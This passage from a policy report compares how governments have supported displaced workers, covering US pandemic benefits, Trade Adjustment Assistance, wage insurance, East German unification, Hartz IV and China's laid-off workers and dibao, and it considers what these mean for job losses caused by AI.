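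The withdrawals let researchers compare similar workers in states with and without the benefits. Coombs, Dube and colleagues did this in 2021 with bank data on more than 18,000 people who had been drawing benefits in April. By early August, the withdrawals had cut the share receiving benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share in work by 4.4 points, or about one more person in work for every eight who lost benefits. Average benefits fell by $278 a week and earnings rose by $14, so most people were much worse off.

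Holzer, Hubbard and Strain found a stronger effect in national survey data. Unemployed people aged 25 to 54 became about two-thirds more likely to move into work in states that ended the benefits early. The two findings can be reconciled because only a minority of the unemployed find work in any month, so even a large proportional rise leaves most of them without a job. The benefits kept some people out of work in mid-2021, but ending them early took income from many more.

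### Why the expansion left no permanent reform

The pandemic programmes ended in September 2021 and the old rules returned. Congress had built them on top of the state schemes, so to end them it did not have to repeal anything or persuade the states to change their laws. Ministers in interwar Britain had loosened the rules of the insurance fund itself, which made their concessions harder to withdraw.

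Cost was another obstacle, because federal borrowing had paid for the expansion and a permanent version would have needed higher employer taxes or a lasting federal commitment. Reports of fraud and labour shortages gave opponents good arguments. Unemployment also fell quickly, to an average of 3.8% in fiscal 2022, so few voters still needed the benefits. Evermore argues that reform stalls after every crisis because Congress has no time to rebuild the scheme during a recession and little interest afterwards. National commissions recommended broad reforms in 1980 and 1996, with little result.

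Some states have since become less generous. Oklahoma cut the maximum duration of benefits from 26 weeks to 16 in a 2022 law, and Louisiana passed a law in 2024 that allows only 12 weeks when unemployment is at or below 5%, according to Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance reform activity in the states*. Congress set aside $2 billion in 2021 to fight fraud and make payments faster and fairer. It halved that funding in 2023, and the second Trump administration took back money that had already gone to states.

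Several Democrats in Congress still want a general overhaul. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) would have the federal government pay the full cost of Extended Benefits and would improve their triggers. Senator Ron Wyden, one of its supporters, has also proposed a bill aimed at AI job loss. Neither bill has become law. One of the few changes the current Congress has made concerns benefits for millionaires, and Legis1 reports that it will have almost no effect on the budget.

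## Help reserved for one cause: US trade adjustment assistance and wage insurance

From 1962 to 2022, the United States offered Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. TAA gave them free training and much longer benefits than other unemployed people could get, but only after officials agreed that trade was to blame. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that politicians, academics and AI companies have cited TAA as a model for helping workers displaced by AI. Any such scheme needs an attribution test, a requirement to show that a particular factor caused the job loss.

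### A promise made to win support for lower tariffs

Lower tariffs make goods cheaper for everyone, but some workers lose their jobs because their employers can't compete with imports. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1939 that a government could tax the people who gained from freer trade and compensate those who lost, leaving nobody worse off. In 1954 David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, proposed such a programme to a commission on trade policy, which rejected it by 16 votes to 1.

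John F. Kennedy took up the idea as a senator, and it helped him win union support for his 1960 presidential campaign. When he asked Congress for the power to cut tariffs in 1962, he offered help for displaced workers as part of the bargain. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists the programme's aims as easing the move to new work, compensating people for their losses and reducing political pressure for protectionism. (Some later studies suggest that it did soften voters' reactions to job losses from trade.)

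Trade adjustment assistance helped nobody in its first seven years. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. The tariff commission, which judged the claims, read this rule strictly. It rejected all 26 early applications and approved the first ones in November 1969. By the 1970s union leaders were calling the programme "burial insurance".

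Congress loosened the test in 1974, again as part of a law to promote trade. Officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, about half of them in 1980. The Reagan administration cut the benefits and judged claims much more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to less than 15% in 1981 and 1982.

### Proving that trade took the job

Under the later rules, a group of three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state job centre could file a two-page petition with the Department of Labor. An investigator then looked for one of three main patterns: the firm's sales or output had fallen while competing imports rose, the firm had moved the work abroad, or it had lost business with another firm that trade had already harmed. Trade had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers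 and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) explains that this meant an important cause, but not necessarily the biggest one.

If the petition succeeded, it covered everyone the firm laid off from that workplace, from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision. Each worker then had to apply separately. They had to be entitled to ordinary unemployment benefit and to have worked for the firm for at least 26 weeks in the previous year. Most also had to enrol in approved training, usually within 26 weeks of losing the job or of the group's certification.

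TAA paid the same weekly amount as the worker's state unemployment benefit, but for longer. Someone who stayed in training could draw unemployment benefit and the TAA allowance for up to 130 weeks in total. At Florida's maximum of $275 a week, that would come to $35,750, compared with $3,300 from 12 weeks of ordinary benefit. Training cost the government about another $15,000 for each person who completed it in 2019.

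The test required a lot of judgment. Firms often face cheaper imports, falling demand and new machinery at the same time, and investigators had to decide how much of a layoff was due to trade. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, shows that their decisions varied widely even within the same industry. A petition was about six percentage points more likely to succeed if its investigator's approval rate in other cases was ten points higher. Petitions from employers were 22 points more likely to succeed than those from state job centres. Employers know why they cut jobs, so their petitions may have been better documented, but laid-off workers had no control over whether their employer filed one.

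### Who got help, and why it ended

Between 1974 and 2016, petitions for trade adjustment assistance (TAA) covered about 8.2 million workers, and officials approved the claims of roughly 63% of them. Many displaced workers never had a petition filed for them. Only 25% to 45% of the workers offered TAA took it up, according to an estimate cited by Hyman.

The programme's largest test was the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s, often called the China shock, which eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs. Leibenluft compares this with the roughly 130,000 workers TAA covered each year between 2004 and 2006, fewer than 50,000 of whom entered training. The comparison mixes a total over several years with an annual figure, but even ten years at that rate would have covered only 1.3 million workers, some of whom had lost their jobs to trade with other countries. If 25% to 45% of them had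 taken up the help, it would have reached 325,000 to 585,000 people.

Service workers could not use TAA until 2009, and they lost access whenever Congress let the more generous rules lapse. They were eligible for little more than a decade of the programme's 60 years.

Congress usually renewed TAA alongside laws that expanded trade, so the program depended on a political bargain that both parties gradually abandoned. The 2015 renewal included an end date, and Congress did not act on President Biden's 2022 request for an extension. Officials stopped certifying workers on 1 July 2022. Workers who already had a certificate but had not yet lost their jobs got nothing, including 1,925 at an Electrolux plant in Tennessee, according to the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025).

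People kept filing petitions after the programme closed. By March 2025 the department held 1,147, covering 192,296 workers, and all but 28 had been filed since the closure. Many concerned office and technology workers, including 1,976 at Cisco and 956 at Google. The law forbids the department to investigate them, so no official will decide whether offshoring, AI or something else caused those layoffs.

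### Disability benefits as the fallback

Many workers hurt by Chinese imports turned to disability benefits. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed the earnings of individual Americans from 1992 to 2007. People who worked in 1991 in industries that later faced fast-growing imports earned less over the period than workers in other industries and were more likely to receive public disability benefits. Hyman summarizes this research as showing that they relied on disability insurance rather than TAA.

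Social Security Disability Insurance is a contributory scheme for people whose health prevents them from working. Whether someone with a bad back applies depends partly on whether they can find a job they are still able to do. Nearly a million more people applied because of the recession of 2007–09, and about 42% of them received benefits. For displaced workers it is a poor substitute for unemployment insurance, because healthy workers don't qualify, applicants have to show that they can't work, and people who receive it tend to work less afterwards.

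Industrial robots seem to have had the opposite effect to Chinese imports. In *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues (2026) compared changes in disability applications between 2004 and 2016 across American local labour markets. Because areas where business is booming may both buy more robots and have fewer applicants, the researchers predicted each area's robot use from its mix of industries in 1970 and the earlier spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

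Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. That amounts to about 35,000 fewer applications a year nationwide, which would save the government an expected $3.4 billion in future disability and health costs. Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rose in the areas with more robots. Altindag and colleagues suggest that robots took over some of the most strenuous and dangerous tasks, allowing people with health problems to keep working.

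This finding comes mostly from one industry, since car makers installed 81% of the new robots. The estimates hold up under several checks for the ups and downs of that industry, but they mostly compare car-making areas with everywhere else. The study also measures each area's total applications, so some displaced workers could have gone onto disability benefits even as the total fell.

The contrast with the China shock still suggests that demand for disability benefits depends on whether local jobs survive, since imports closed many factories while robots changed the work in factories that stayed open. AI that takes over office work would relieve few people of physical strain, so there is less reason to expect it to reduce disability applications as robots did.

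### Whether the training worked

For decades, most evaluations found that TAA did little for its participants. The most influential one, a 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica for the Department of Labor, compared participants with similar people who had claimed only unemployment insurance. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much income during training that they were worse off overall. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used this evaluation to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

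Comparisons like this can mislead, because people who choose two years of training may have worse job prospects than those who don't. The participants in Mathematica's study also finished their training during a severe recession. Hyman based a better comparison on how the Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators. Petitions went mainly to whoever had time, so similar workers from the same industry could get a lenient or a strict investigator by chance. He used tax and employment records to follow about 300,000 displaced workers for up to ten years.

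Workers whose petitions succeeded gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions had failed. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. In areas with high unemployment, they were much more likely to move or change industry.

The annual gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. It lasted longer in states where training courses were longer, which suggests that short vocational courses taught skills that soon lost their value. Skills learned through retraining could become outdated even sooner when technology is changing fast.

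Hyman's method is much more convincing than the earlier comparisons, but it measures the effect on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. Workers with the clearest claims may have gained more or less than those in borderline cases. He estimates that the programme's annual return to society was between zero and 9%, and that the extra taxes participants paid did not cover its cost.

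### Wage insurance

Older workers have fewer years to benefit from retraining, so in 2002 Congress began to test an alternative for people aged 50 and over. If they took a new job that paid less than their old one, the government made up half the difference for up to two years. The total payment could not exceed $10,000, and nobody could claim it while earning more than $50,000 a year. Congress expanded this wage insurance in 2009, and more than 30,000 people had received it by 2021.

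A 52-year-old machine operator who earned $48,000 a year and finds a new job at $36,000 would receive half of the $12,000 gap in wage insurance, which is $6,000 a year or $500 a month. This would bring the worker's income to $42,000 a year. The payments would reach the $10,000 limit after 20 months, and the worker's income would then drop to $36,000.

The two-year period began when the worker found a job or ran out of unemployment insurance, whichever came first. In a state that paid 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, a machine operator who took a year to find the same job would have 18 months of wage insurance left, worth $9,000.

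The limits made the scheme far less useful to well-paid workers, as the table shows for people who found work quickly.

| Old annual wage | New annual wage | Wages lost over two years | Total payment | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $32,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| $48,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 | 42% |
| $130,000 | $50,000 | $160,000 | $10,000 | 6% |
| $130,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 | $0 | 0% |

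Wage insurance should shorten unemployment by making low-paid jobs more attractive, which gives people more reason to look for them. It could also lead people to settle for worse jobs. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested this by comparing workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups were otherwise very similar, and had usually lost their jobs in the same kind of mass layoff.

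Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could reduce employment and hide the effect of wage insurance. To account for this, the researchers measured the same change at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed and who therefore could not get wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, employment jumped by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 among workers whose petitions had succeeded and fell by 7.7 points among those whose petitions had failed. The difference, about 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

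Access to wage insurance raised the share of people in work by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect had faded to zero after four years because workers without access had caught up. Over those four years, people with access earned $18,260 (27%) more in wages, mainly because they found work about three months sooner. There was no sign that they ended up in worse jobs. Long spells out of work tend to reduce the wages people are offered, so finding a job sooner may have offset the effect of their willingness to accept lower pay.

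The estimate depends on the assumption that disability insurance affected both groups of petitioners equally. A check at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change, supports that assumption. However, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, found only small effects when it compared workers in their early fifties with those in their late forties. The researchers now think that comparison was biased, because employment after a layoff declines with age anyway. There is good evidence that the effect is positive, but its size is uncertain.

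### Whether it paid for itself

Hyman and colleagues calculate that the government gained more from wage insurance than it spent. Over four years, it gained $10,818 per eligible worker, slightly more than half from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from income tax on higher earnings. It spent about $2,970 per eligible worker on payments and $149 on administration. The researchers assumed that everyone who knew about the scheme drew the average amount, so the payment figure is probably too high.

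Some of these savings would be smaller in a general scheme. TAA participants could draw benefits for up to 130 weeks, so getting them back to work sooner usually saved the government money. Most other people's benefits run out within 26 weeks, and getting them back to work after that saves nothing on benefits. But the extra tax alone, around $5,000 per worker, would still have covered the cost.

The bigger uncertainty is what would happen if millions of people had wage insurance. Fewer than 0.3% of new claimants were eligible for the TAA version, and employers didn't know who they were. If most applicants had it, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up half the difference, much as English farmers did when parishes topped up wages. Workers with wage insurance might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have found. This would matter most in a slump, when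 there are too few jobs.

### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Two other countries tried wage insurance with less success. In five cities, Canada offered a random sample of displaced workers 75% of their wage loss for two years, more than the American scheme paid. The effects were modest. Workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks to qualify, and many couldn't find a suitable one in time.

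When displaced workers aged 50 and over took a lower-paid job, Germany paid them half of their wage loss in the first year and 30% in the second. They had to apply before starting the new job, and few did. In one study, telling some eligible workers about the scheme made more of them aware of it but barely increased its use. The study's estimates were too imprecise to show whether the scheme worked. Other German studies found minimal effects and reported that job centres showed little interest in the scheme.

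Hyman and colleagues think these rules explain much of the difference, and some American evidence supports this. More than 30% of the eligible workers in their study who found a job took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. The American pilot had the same deadline before 2009, and few people received payments from it. Still, the Canadian trial had a small sample but assigned workers at random, which is normally the most reliable method. Its results are a reason to doubt that a national scheme would match the American estimates.

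### Could an attribution test work for AI?

An attribution test could work for some AI layoffs. If a company closes a call centre and gives the work to a chatbot, investigators could examine its contracts and staffing records much as they once examined import figures. They would still have to separate the effect of AI from those of weak sales, high interest rates and offshoring. TAA's record suggests that similar workers would get different decisions depending on who handled the case. Employers might also skew the result by blaming AI to get their former workers longer benefits at public expense, or by denying that they used it to avoid bad publicity.

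The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending TAA to automation with a simpler test. The Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations, and workers would explain in their applications how they lost their jobs. This would avoid many disputes about individual employers, but officials would have to decide which occupations to list, and researchers still disagree about whether unemployment has risen faster in the occupations most exposed to AI. The program could also cover layoffs unrelated to automation in listed occupations and would exclude workers displaced by AI in unlisted ones.

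Neither version can deal with hiring that never happens. Suppose a firm employs 100 junior analysts, and 20 of them leave each year for other jobs. The firm normally replaces them, but it stops when it starts using AI. After two years it has 60 junior analysts and has laid no one off, so no group of workers can petition and no investigator has a case to examine. Even the firm can't identify the people who would have filled the other 40 jobs. So far, AI seems to be lowering young people's employment mainly through reduced hiring.

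A government could help these people by supporting all young jobseekers or all long-term unemployed people, but it would then no longer be testing whether AI caused their unemployment. Leibenluft favours better support for all displaced workers, with targeted help only as a supplement. He also points out that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more help than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason. In 1973, President Nixon similarly proposed replacing TAA with more generous unemployment benefits for everyone, but Congress kept the separate programme.

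Wage insurance has an advantage here because it doesn't require proof of what caused the job loss. Officials only have to know what a worker earned before and what they earn now, and payroll records show both. But wage insurance can't help people who find no work, or graduates looking for their first job.

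## Mass layoffs in East Germany and China in the 1990s

East Germany lost about a third of its jobs in the two years after it joined the West German economy in 1990. Chinese state and collective firms laid off at least 50 million workers over about a decade from the mid-1990s. Both countries had promised their people work, so neither had an insurance fund that could pay for mass unemployment. East Germans could draw on contributions and taxes from West Germany, which was rich and still had most of its jobs. Chinese workers at first depended heavily on the firms that had laid them off, many of which were bankrupt.

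### The collapse of East German employment

The two German states formed an economic and monetary union on 1 July 1990, three months before they became one country. East German firms suddenly had to pay wages in West German marks and compete with western products, while their old export markets were breaking down. *The Post-Unification German Labor Market* (Bonin and Zimmermann, 2000) cites an early estimate that only 8% of East German workers worked in firms that could cover their operating costs. *Economic Collapse and a New Beginning after 1990* (German History in Documents and Images, 2020) reports that East German industrial production two years after unification was 73% lower than in 1989.

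East German employment fell from 9.89 million at the end of 1989 to just over 6 million in 1992, and was still about that level in 1998. Unemployment had officially not existed under communism. The Los Angeles Times' *E. German Jobless Rate Soared 25% as Regime Waned* reported that nearly 450,000 people were unemployed by September 1990. In 1992, the number was almost 1.2 million.

That figure left out people on short-time work, training courses and job creation schemes. Including them, Bonin and Zimmermann find that about 2.4 million people, almost 30% of the labour force, were in effect without a job at the end of 1991. About 600,000 people of working age had moved west by the end of 1994, and more than 350,000 commuted there in 1992. If all the movers and commuters had stayed in the east and found no work, the rate would have reached 37% in 1992.

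### Insurance for people who had never paid in

East Germany had no unemployment insurance, because its constitution guaranteed everyone a job. West Germany quickly extended its own scheme to the east and counted earlier employment in East German firms as insured work. Someone who lost a job in the autumn of 1990 could therefore claim benefit after paying into the western fund for only a few months. In the early 1990s the benefit was 63% of a single worker's net earnings and 68% of a married worker's, according to the US Library of Congress's country study of Germany. Workers whose benefit ran out could claim means-tested unemployment assistance.

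Germany, like Britain in 1921, paid benefits ahead of contributions. Britain's fund soon had to borrow because the slump hit the whole country, but most of Germany's contributors lived in the west and still had jobs.

The break-even formula shows how much sharing a fund with the west helped. Suppose the east had a fifth of the labour force and 30% unemployment, the west had 6% unemployment, and wages were the same in both. To pay half the average wage to everyone unemployed, a separate eastern fund would need 21.4% of payroll and a western one 3.2%. A shared fund would need 6.1% everywhere. Eastern wages were in fact lower, which would reduce the shared rate somewhat. The actual contribution in 1995 was 6.5% of wages, split equally between workers and employers, and it also had to pay for training and job creation.

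### Short-time work, early retirement and job creation

The government first tried to slow the layoffs through short-time work, in which a firm cuts its workers' hours instead of dismissing them and the insurance fund replaces part of their lost pay. Germany normally uses this to help firms through a temporary fall in demand. The terms were more generous in the east, where many people on short-time work were producing nothing. About 2 million people were on it in the first half of 1991. Together they lost hours equal to 1.1 million full-time jobs, or more than half of their working time on average.

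Most of their jobs never came back, and many of the workers became unemployed soon afterwards. The Federal Labour Office, which ran the insurance fund, then shifted its effort to other schemes. The table gives Bonin and Zimmermann's figures for the peak number of people on each.

| Scheme | Peak | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short-time work | First half of 1991 | About 2,000,000 |
| Early retirement | 1993 | 893,000 |
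| Training | 1992 | Almost 500,000 |
| Job creation | 1992 | 388,000 |

People aged 55 and over could apply for early retirement until the end of 1992, and few who took it ever worked again. Job creation schemes employed people on public works that were not supposed to compete with private firms, and the Federal Labour Office paid 80% to 100% of their wages. In some regions these jobs at first paid better than ordinary ones, so the government reduced their hours in 1993. The schemes still had 351,000 participants in 1999. Participants in the east that year equalled 18.9% of the unemployed there, compared with 2.7% in the west.

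Bonin and Zimmermann conclude from a review of evaluations that training and job creation did little to help people find regular work, though they may have eased the hardship of unemployment. The University of Halle's *Labor Market* goes further, describing job creation and short-time work with zero hours as traps. People who lost their jobs early often found work in the new firms and kept it, while those on the schemes missed a period of relatively open hiring that was already ending in 1992. Those who lost their jobs early may have been younger or better qualified, so the comparison probably overstates the harm the schemes did.

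These schemes also had a political purpose, because the government feared unrest in the east and mass migration to the west. Paying people to stay where they were reduced both risks. Ketzmerick (2016) describes many of the measures as crucial to the transition, particularly those that updated people's qualifications. But short-time work, job creation and early retirement left firms with unbalanced age structures and made it harder for younger people to establish themselves in work.

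East Germany's experience suggests that short-time work is poorly suited to lasting displacement. It keeps workers attached to their firm, which helps only if the firm will need them again. If it won't, the scheme delays job loss, and its value depends on whether workers can use that time to find or train for another job.

### Who paid for the east

West German workers and their employers paid much of the cost through higher contributions. The combined rate for pensions, health, unemployment and long-term care insurance rose from 35.5% of gross wages in 1990 to 42.1% in 1998. Unification accounted for about three percentage points of this rise, according to *Economic Reform and the Political Economy of the German Welfare State* (Streeck and Trampusch, 2005). Other causes included higher health costs and the introduction of long-term care insurance in 1995.

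Taxpayers also contributed. The law required the federal government to cover any deficit in the unemployment insurance fund, so a shortfall no longer had to lead to a dispute like the one that broke up the coalition in 1930. In 1993 the federal government gave the fund a grant worth €13 billion for the extra costs of unification. The government also supported the pension fund, which was paying for much of the early retirement. At the end of 1997 it raised value added tax from 15% to 16% to avoid another increase in pension contributions.

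The financing was hard to follow because the government kept moving money between the funds. From 1992, for example, the unemployment fund had to pay pension contributions for eastern workers in job creation schemes, which helped the pension fund but raised the cost of unemployment insurance.

### A national cost on the payroll

Rebuilding the east was a national project, but contributions spread its cost unevenly. Civil servants and self-employed people paid nothing into the unemployment insurance fund, and employees paid only on earnings up to a ceiling (93,600 marks a year in the west in 1995). Worker and employer together paid 6.5% of the wage for someone who earned half the ceiling, but only 3.25% for someone who earned twice the ceiling. An income tax would have collected more from high earners and also reached people outside the insurance scheme.

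Contributions also made labour more expensive. In Streeck and Trampusch's example, a worker who wants to take home €1,600 a month before income tax needs a gross wage of €2,000, which costs the employer €2,400. If employers cut jobs because of the extra cost, the funds lose contributors and gain claimants, so contributions may have to rise again. Service businesses such as restaurants and cleaning firms are especially vulnerable because wages make up much of their costs.

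Streeck and Trampusch blame this cycle for much of Germany's weak employment. They point out that Denmark and Sweden spent at least as much on social security without a similar labour-market crisis, which suggests that the source of the money mattered more than the amount. But those countries differed from Germany in many other ways. German industry also remained highly competitive, and its real labour cost per unit of output fell by 6.8% between 1990 and 1998. The criticism is most convincing for low-paid services, where employers are less able to offset higher costs with better machinery.

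Unification caused less than half of the rise in contributions. Bonin and Zimmermann argue that many people had exaggerated the effect of wage policy on eastern unemployment. A larger share of people wanted to work in the east than in the west, so unemployment was higher there even though the share of people with jobs had almost reached the western level.

Trade unions nevertheless preferred to keep separate insurance funds. They feared that if taxes paid for all benefits, any government could cut them to balance its budget. Employers didn't push hard for change, probably because a tax-funded scheme would have redistributed more from people with high incomes. Finance ministers were also reluctant to provide more money for funds that already needed large subsidies.

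### Hartz IV

By 2002 official unemployment was about 4 million, and the Federal Labour Office had a budget of about €50 billion. That February the government discovered that the office's job placement figures were largely fictional. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat facing an election, appointed a reform commission led by Peter Hartz, the personnel director of Volkswagen. Hartz claimed the commission's proposals could halve unemployment in three years.

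The fourth of the resulting laws, known as Hartz IV, changed the support available after unemployment insurance benefits ran out. Until then, people could move to unemployment assistance, which was means-tested and paid from taxes but still depended on their old wage and had no time limit. Those who didn't qualify could apply to their municipality for social assistance, a flat payment based on need.

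From January 2005, Hartz IV merged unemployment assistance and social assistance into a single means-tested benefit at roughly the level of social assistance. It paid a single person €345 a month in the west and €331 in the east, plus reasonable housing costs. An engineer who had contributed for 25 years and someone who had hardly worked would receive the same standard payment. A related change, fully effective from February 2006, cut the maximum duration of unemployment insurance benefits from 32 months to 12, or 18 for people aged 55 and over.

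Contributors continued to pay for some of the people who had left the insurance scheme. For each person who moved from insurance benefit to the new assistance, the Federal Labour Office had to pay the government nearly €10,000, an expected total of €6.7 billion for 2005. The government had also used insurance contributions to pay for assistance in 1932–33.

Schröder's party lost considerable support over his reforms. Streeck and Trampusch attribute its severe defeats in state elections in Bavaria in 2003 and Hamburg in 2004 to the wider reform package. People protested against Hartz IV, and by the end of 2004 the government had decided that voters had seen enough change for the time being. The coalition lost its majority in an early federal election in September 2005, though high unemployment had also hurt it.

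In a 2004 survey of Germans, 50% said that social insurance faced significant problems and another 44% expected it to collapse, but 80% saw no need for lower pensions. Streeck and Trampusch explain that people regarded benefits earned through contributions almost as private property. This attachment had helped protect social insurance when it was under strain, but it also made people angry once they could be put on a standard payment despite years of contributions.

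### China's laid-off workers

Chinese state firms had provided lifetime jobs, pensions, health care and often housing, an arrangement known as the "iron rice bowl". Many of these firms lost money once they had to compete in a market. In the mid-1990s, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization, its leaders told weaker firms to lay off large numbers of workers. The leaders also sold or merged many smaller firms and let others go bankrupt.

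Solinger (2022), in *China's Old Working Class*, collects estimates that Chinese firms dismissed from 50 million to more than 70 million workers, mainly between 1995 and 2004. The World Bank found that employment in state and collective firms in the cities fell from 145 million in 1994 to 72 million in 2006. Some of that fall probably came from retirement and from firms that changed ownership but kept some of their staff.

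The official unemployment rate barely moved because the government put these workers in a separate category. Laid-off, or *xiagang*, workers had lost their jobs because their firm was in difficulty but still formally belonged to it. Gu (2003), in *Labour Market Insecurities in China*, a paper for the International Labour Organization, shows that adding 12.7 million laid-off state workers raises the 1997 urban unemployment rate from the official 2.7% to 8.9%. The higher figure still excludes workers laid off by collective firms.

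Laid-off workers had good reason to keep this status, because firms, rather than a national fund, were responsible for their pensions and health care, and private employers offered little of either. Many therefore took new jobs without telling the authorities. In a 1998 survey of 3,000 laid-off workers in Shanghai, 971 were earning money from work, and 672 of them had not registered the job. On average they earned about 6% less than before, usually in insecure service jobs.

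### Re-employment centres and bankrupt firms

Shanghai opened the first re-employment centres in July 1996, for textile and electrical-instrument workers. Each centre took over responsibility for workers from their firms, paid them an allowance, and helped them retrain or find work. After three years, anyone still without a job lost their link with the old firm and became officially unemployed. By the end of 1996, 53% of the 84,210 people who had entered the textile centre had left it, most of them for new jobs.

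In June 1998 China's national government told firms with laid-off workers to set up centres across the country. The centres paid an allowance slightly above local unemployment benefit and covered the workers' pension, health and unemployment insurance contributions (China Daily, *Promoting Re-employment*, 2004). Support lasted two or three years, depending on the place. Workers could lose it sooner if they turned down two job offers, and those who refused without good reason to enter a centre received no allowance.

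The local government, the firm and other sources, mainly unemployment insurance, were each supposed to pay a third of the cost. In practice, public budgets provided 52% of the money in 1998, firms 30%, and other sources 18%, including 11% from unemployment insurance. The insurance funds were too small to pay much more. At the end of 1996 they held 8.6 billion yuan, or about 1,055 yuan for each laid-off worker. That would have paid each worker the equivalent of Beijing's poverty line, 290 yuan a month, for less than four months, leaving nothing for other unemployed people.

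Cities also ran their insurance funds separately, so the places that lost the most jobs had the least help from elsewhere. Shanghai laid off 1.09 million workers between 1992 and 1996, but its economy was growing fast and 82% of them had new jobs by the end of 1996. The north-east depended on heavy industry and had fewer private employers. Liaoning, one of its three provinces, had nearly 14% of the country's laid-off workers still looking for work at the end of 1997. The central government promised such areas extra money that city funds could not have raised from their own failing firms.

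According to the government, the system worked well. Labour minister Zhang Zuoji said in 2002 that the centres had helped 90% of laid-off workers, and that 17 million of the 26 million people laid off by state firms since 1998 had found new jobs (China Daily, *17 million former SOE employees get jobs in China*, 2002). The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Social Security and Its Policy* (2004) reported that nearly 19 million of the 24 million people registered at the centres between 1998 and 2003 had found work.

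These figures don't show how long the new jobs lasted or what they paid, and they leave out many workers from collective firms. Solinger's interviews give a much bleaker picture of what happened when a firm had no money. Two men laid off in 1990 by a state shoe factory in Wuhan told her ten years later that 80% of their 300 co-workers had received nothing from the firm since. A woman whose former employer still paid her received 100 yuan a month, which her husband joked about because it bought so little.

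Such interviews can't establish how common the problem was, but other evidence suggests it was widespread. Solinger cites an estimate that 10 million workers were already owed back wages in 1995. By another count, more than 74,000 firms had failed to pay pension contributions after 2000. If a firm disappeared, its workers could lose their allowance, unpaid wages and future pension all at once.

### The minimum living guarantee

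China's means-tested assistance for people in cities is called the minimum living guarantee, or *dibao*. Shanghai introduced it in 1993, and it became national policy in 1997. Each city sets a minimum income per person, and the dibao is supposed to raise poor households to that level. If the minimum is 150 yuan a month, a family of three with a total income of 300 yuan should receive another 150.

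The programme grew from 1.84 million recipients in 1998 (China Labour Bulletin, *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers*, 2005) to 21.8 million in 2003 (China Daily, *Number of government poverty alleviation recipients drops*, 2003). Central and local governments spent 3.76 billion yuan on it in 2000, according to China Daily (2003). In the first eight months of 2003 they spent 9.5 billion yuan, an annual rate nearly four times as high.

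The dibao could grow this quickly because general taxation paid for it, so people needed neither a contribution record nor a solvent former employer. But the average payment in 2003 was only about 55 yuan a month per person. Even the full minimum averaged 154 yuan a month in mid-2005, while the average urban worker had earned 1,335 yuan a month in 2004.

Under the dibao's rules, a household that earns another yuan should lose a yuan of benefit, which is the same flaw the Speenhamland scales of 1795 had. Using household surveys, Ravallion and Chen (2015), in *Benefit Incidence with Incentive Effects, Measurement Errors and Latent Heterogeneity*, estimated that recipients actually lost only about 12% to 14% of any extra income, and 27% in Beijing. The losses were smaller than the rules required because local officials didn't apply them strictly. The estimate assumes that some kinds of income,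 such as regular wages, don't respond to the benefit.

Individual recipients can lose much more than the average. A man in Chongqing gave up his dibao when he found odd jobs and had to wait four months before he could apply again. He earned 500 yuan in that time and lost 840 yuan in benefits. People who can find only irregular work have a strong reason to refuse it if one month's wages could end their benefits.

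### Who received it

Household surveys found that the dibao missed most of the people who qualified for it. Out of every 1,000 registered city residents in 2004, about 77 had incomes low enough to qualify, but only 22 of them (29%) received it. Another 17 people, about 43% of all recipients, received it although their incomes appeared too high. By 2007 the share of eligible people it reached had risen to 39%, Solinger reports.

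Chen, Ravallion and Wang (2006), in *Di Bao*, found that China's dibao programme targeted poor people better than any other programme in the developing world, but that most poor people received nothing from it. Both findings can be true because most common measures of targeting are based on where the money goes, and a programme can do well on them while helping few of the people who need it. Surveys also record incomes imperfectly, so some of the apparent errors may not be real, but the second finding held even after a generous allowance for such mistakes.

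The rules also excluded migrants from the countryside, who couldn't claim in the cities where they worked because they were not registered there. Solinger describes families who became ineligible because they had bought a computer or paid for extra schooling. These rules kept costs down but made it harder for laid-off workers' children to get better jobs.

China could have afforded to cover more people, but its leaders chose a much smaller programme. The urban dibao cost about 0.10% of GDP in 2007. Paying the same average benefit to everyone who qualified but received nothing would have raised the cost to roughly 0.24%, based on 2004 coverage figures. In 2009, the urban and rural programmes together cost 0.25% of GDP, compared with an average of 1.6% for similar programmes in other developing countries. East Germany received far more help because western money was available and the government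 had to persuade easterners to stay.

### Relief and protest

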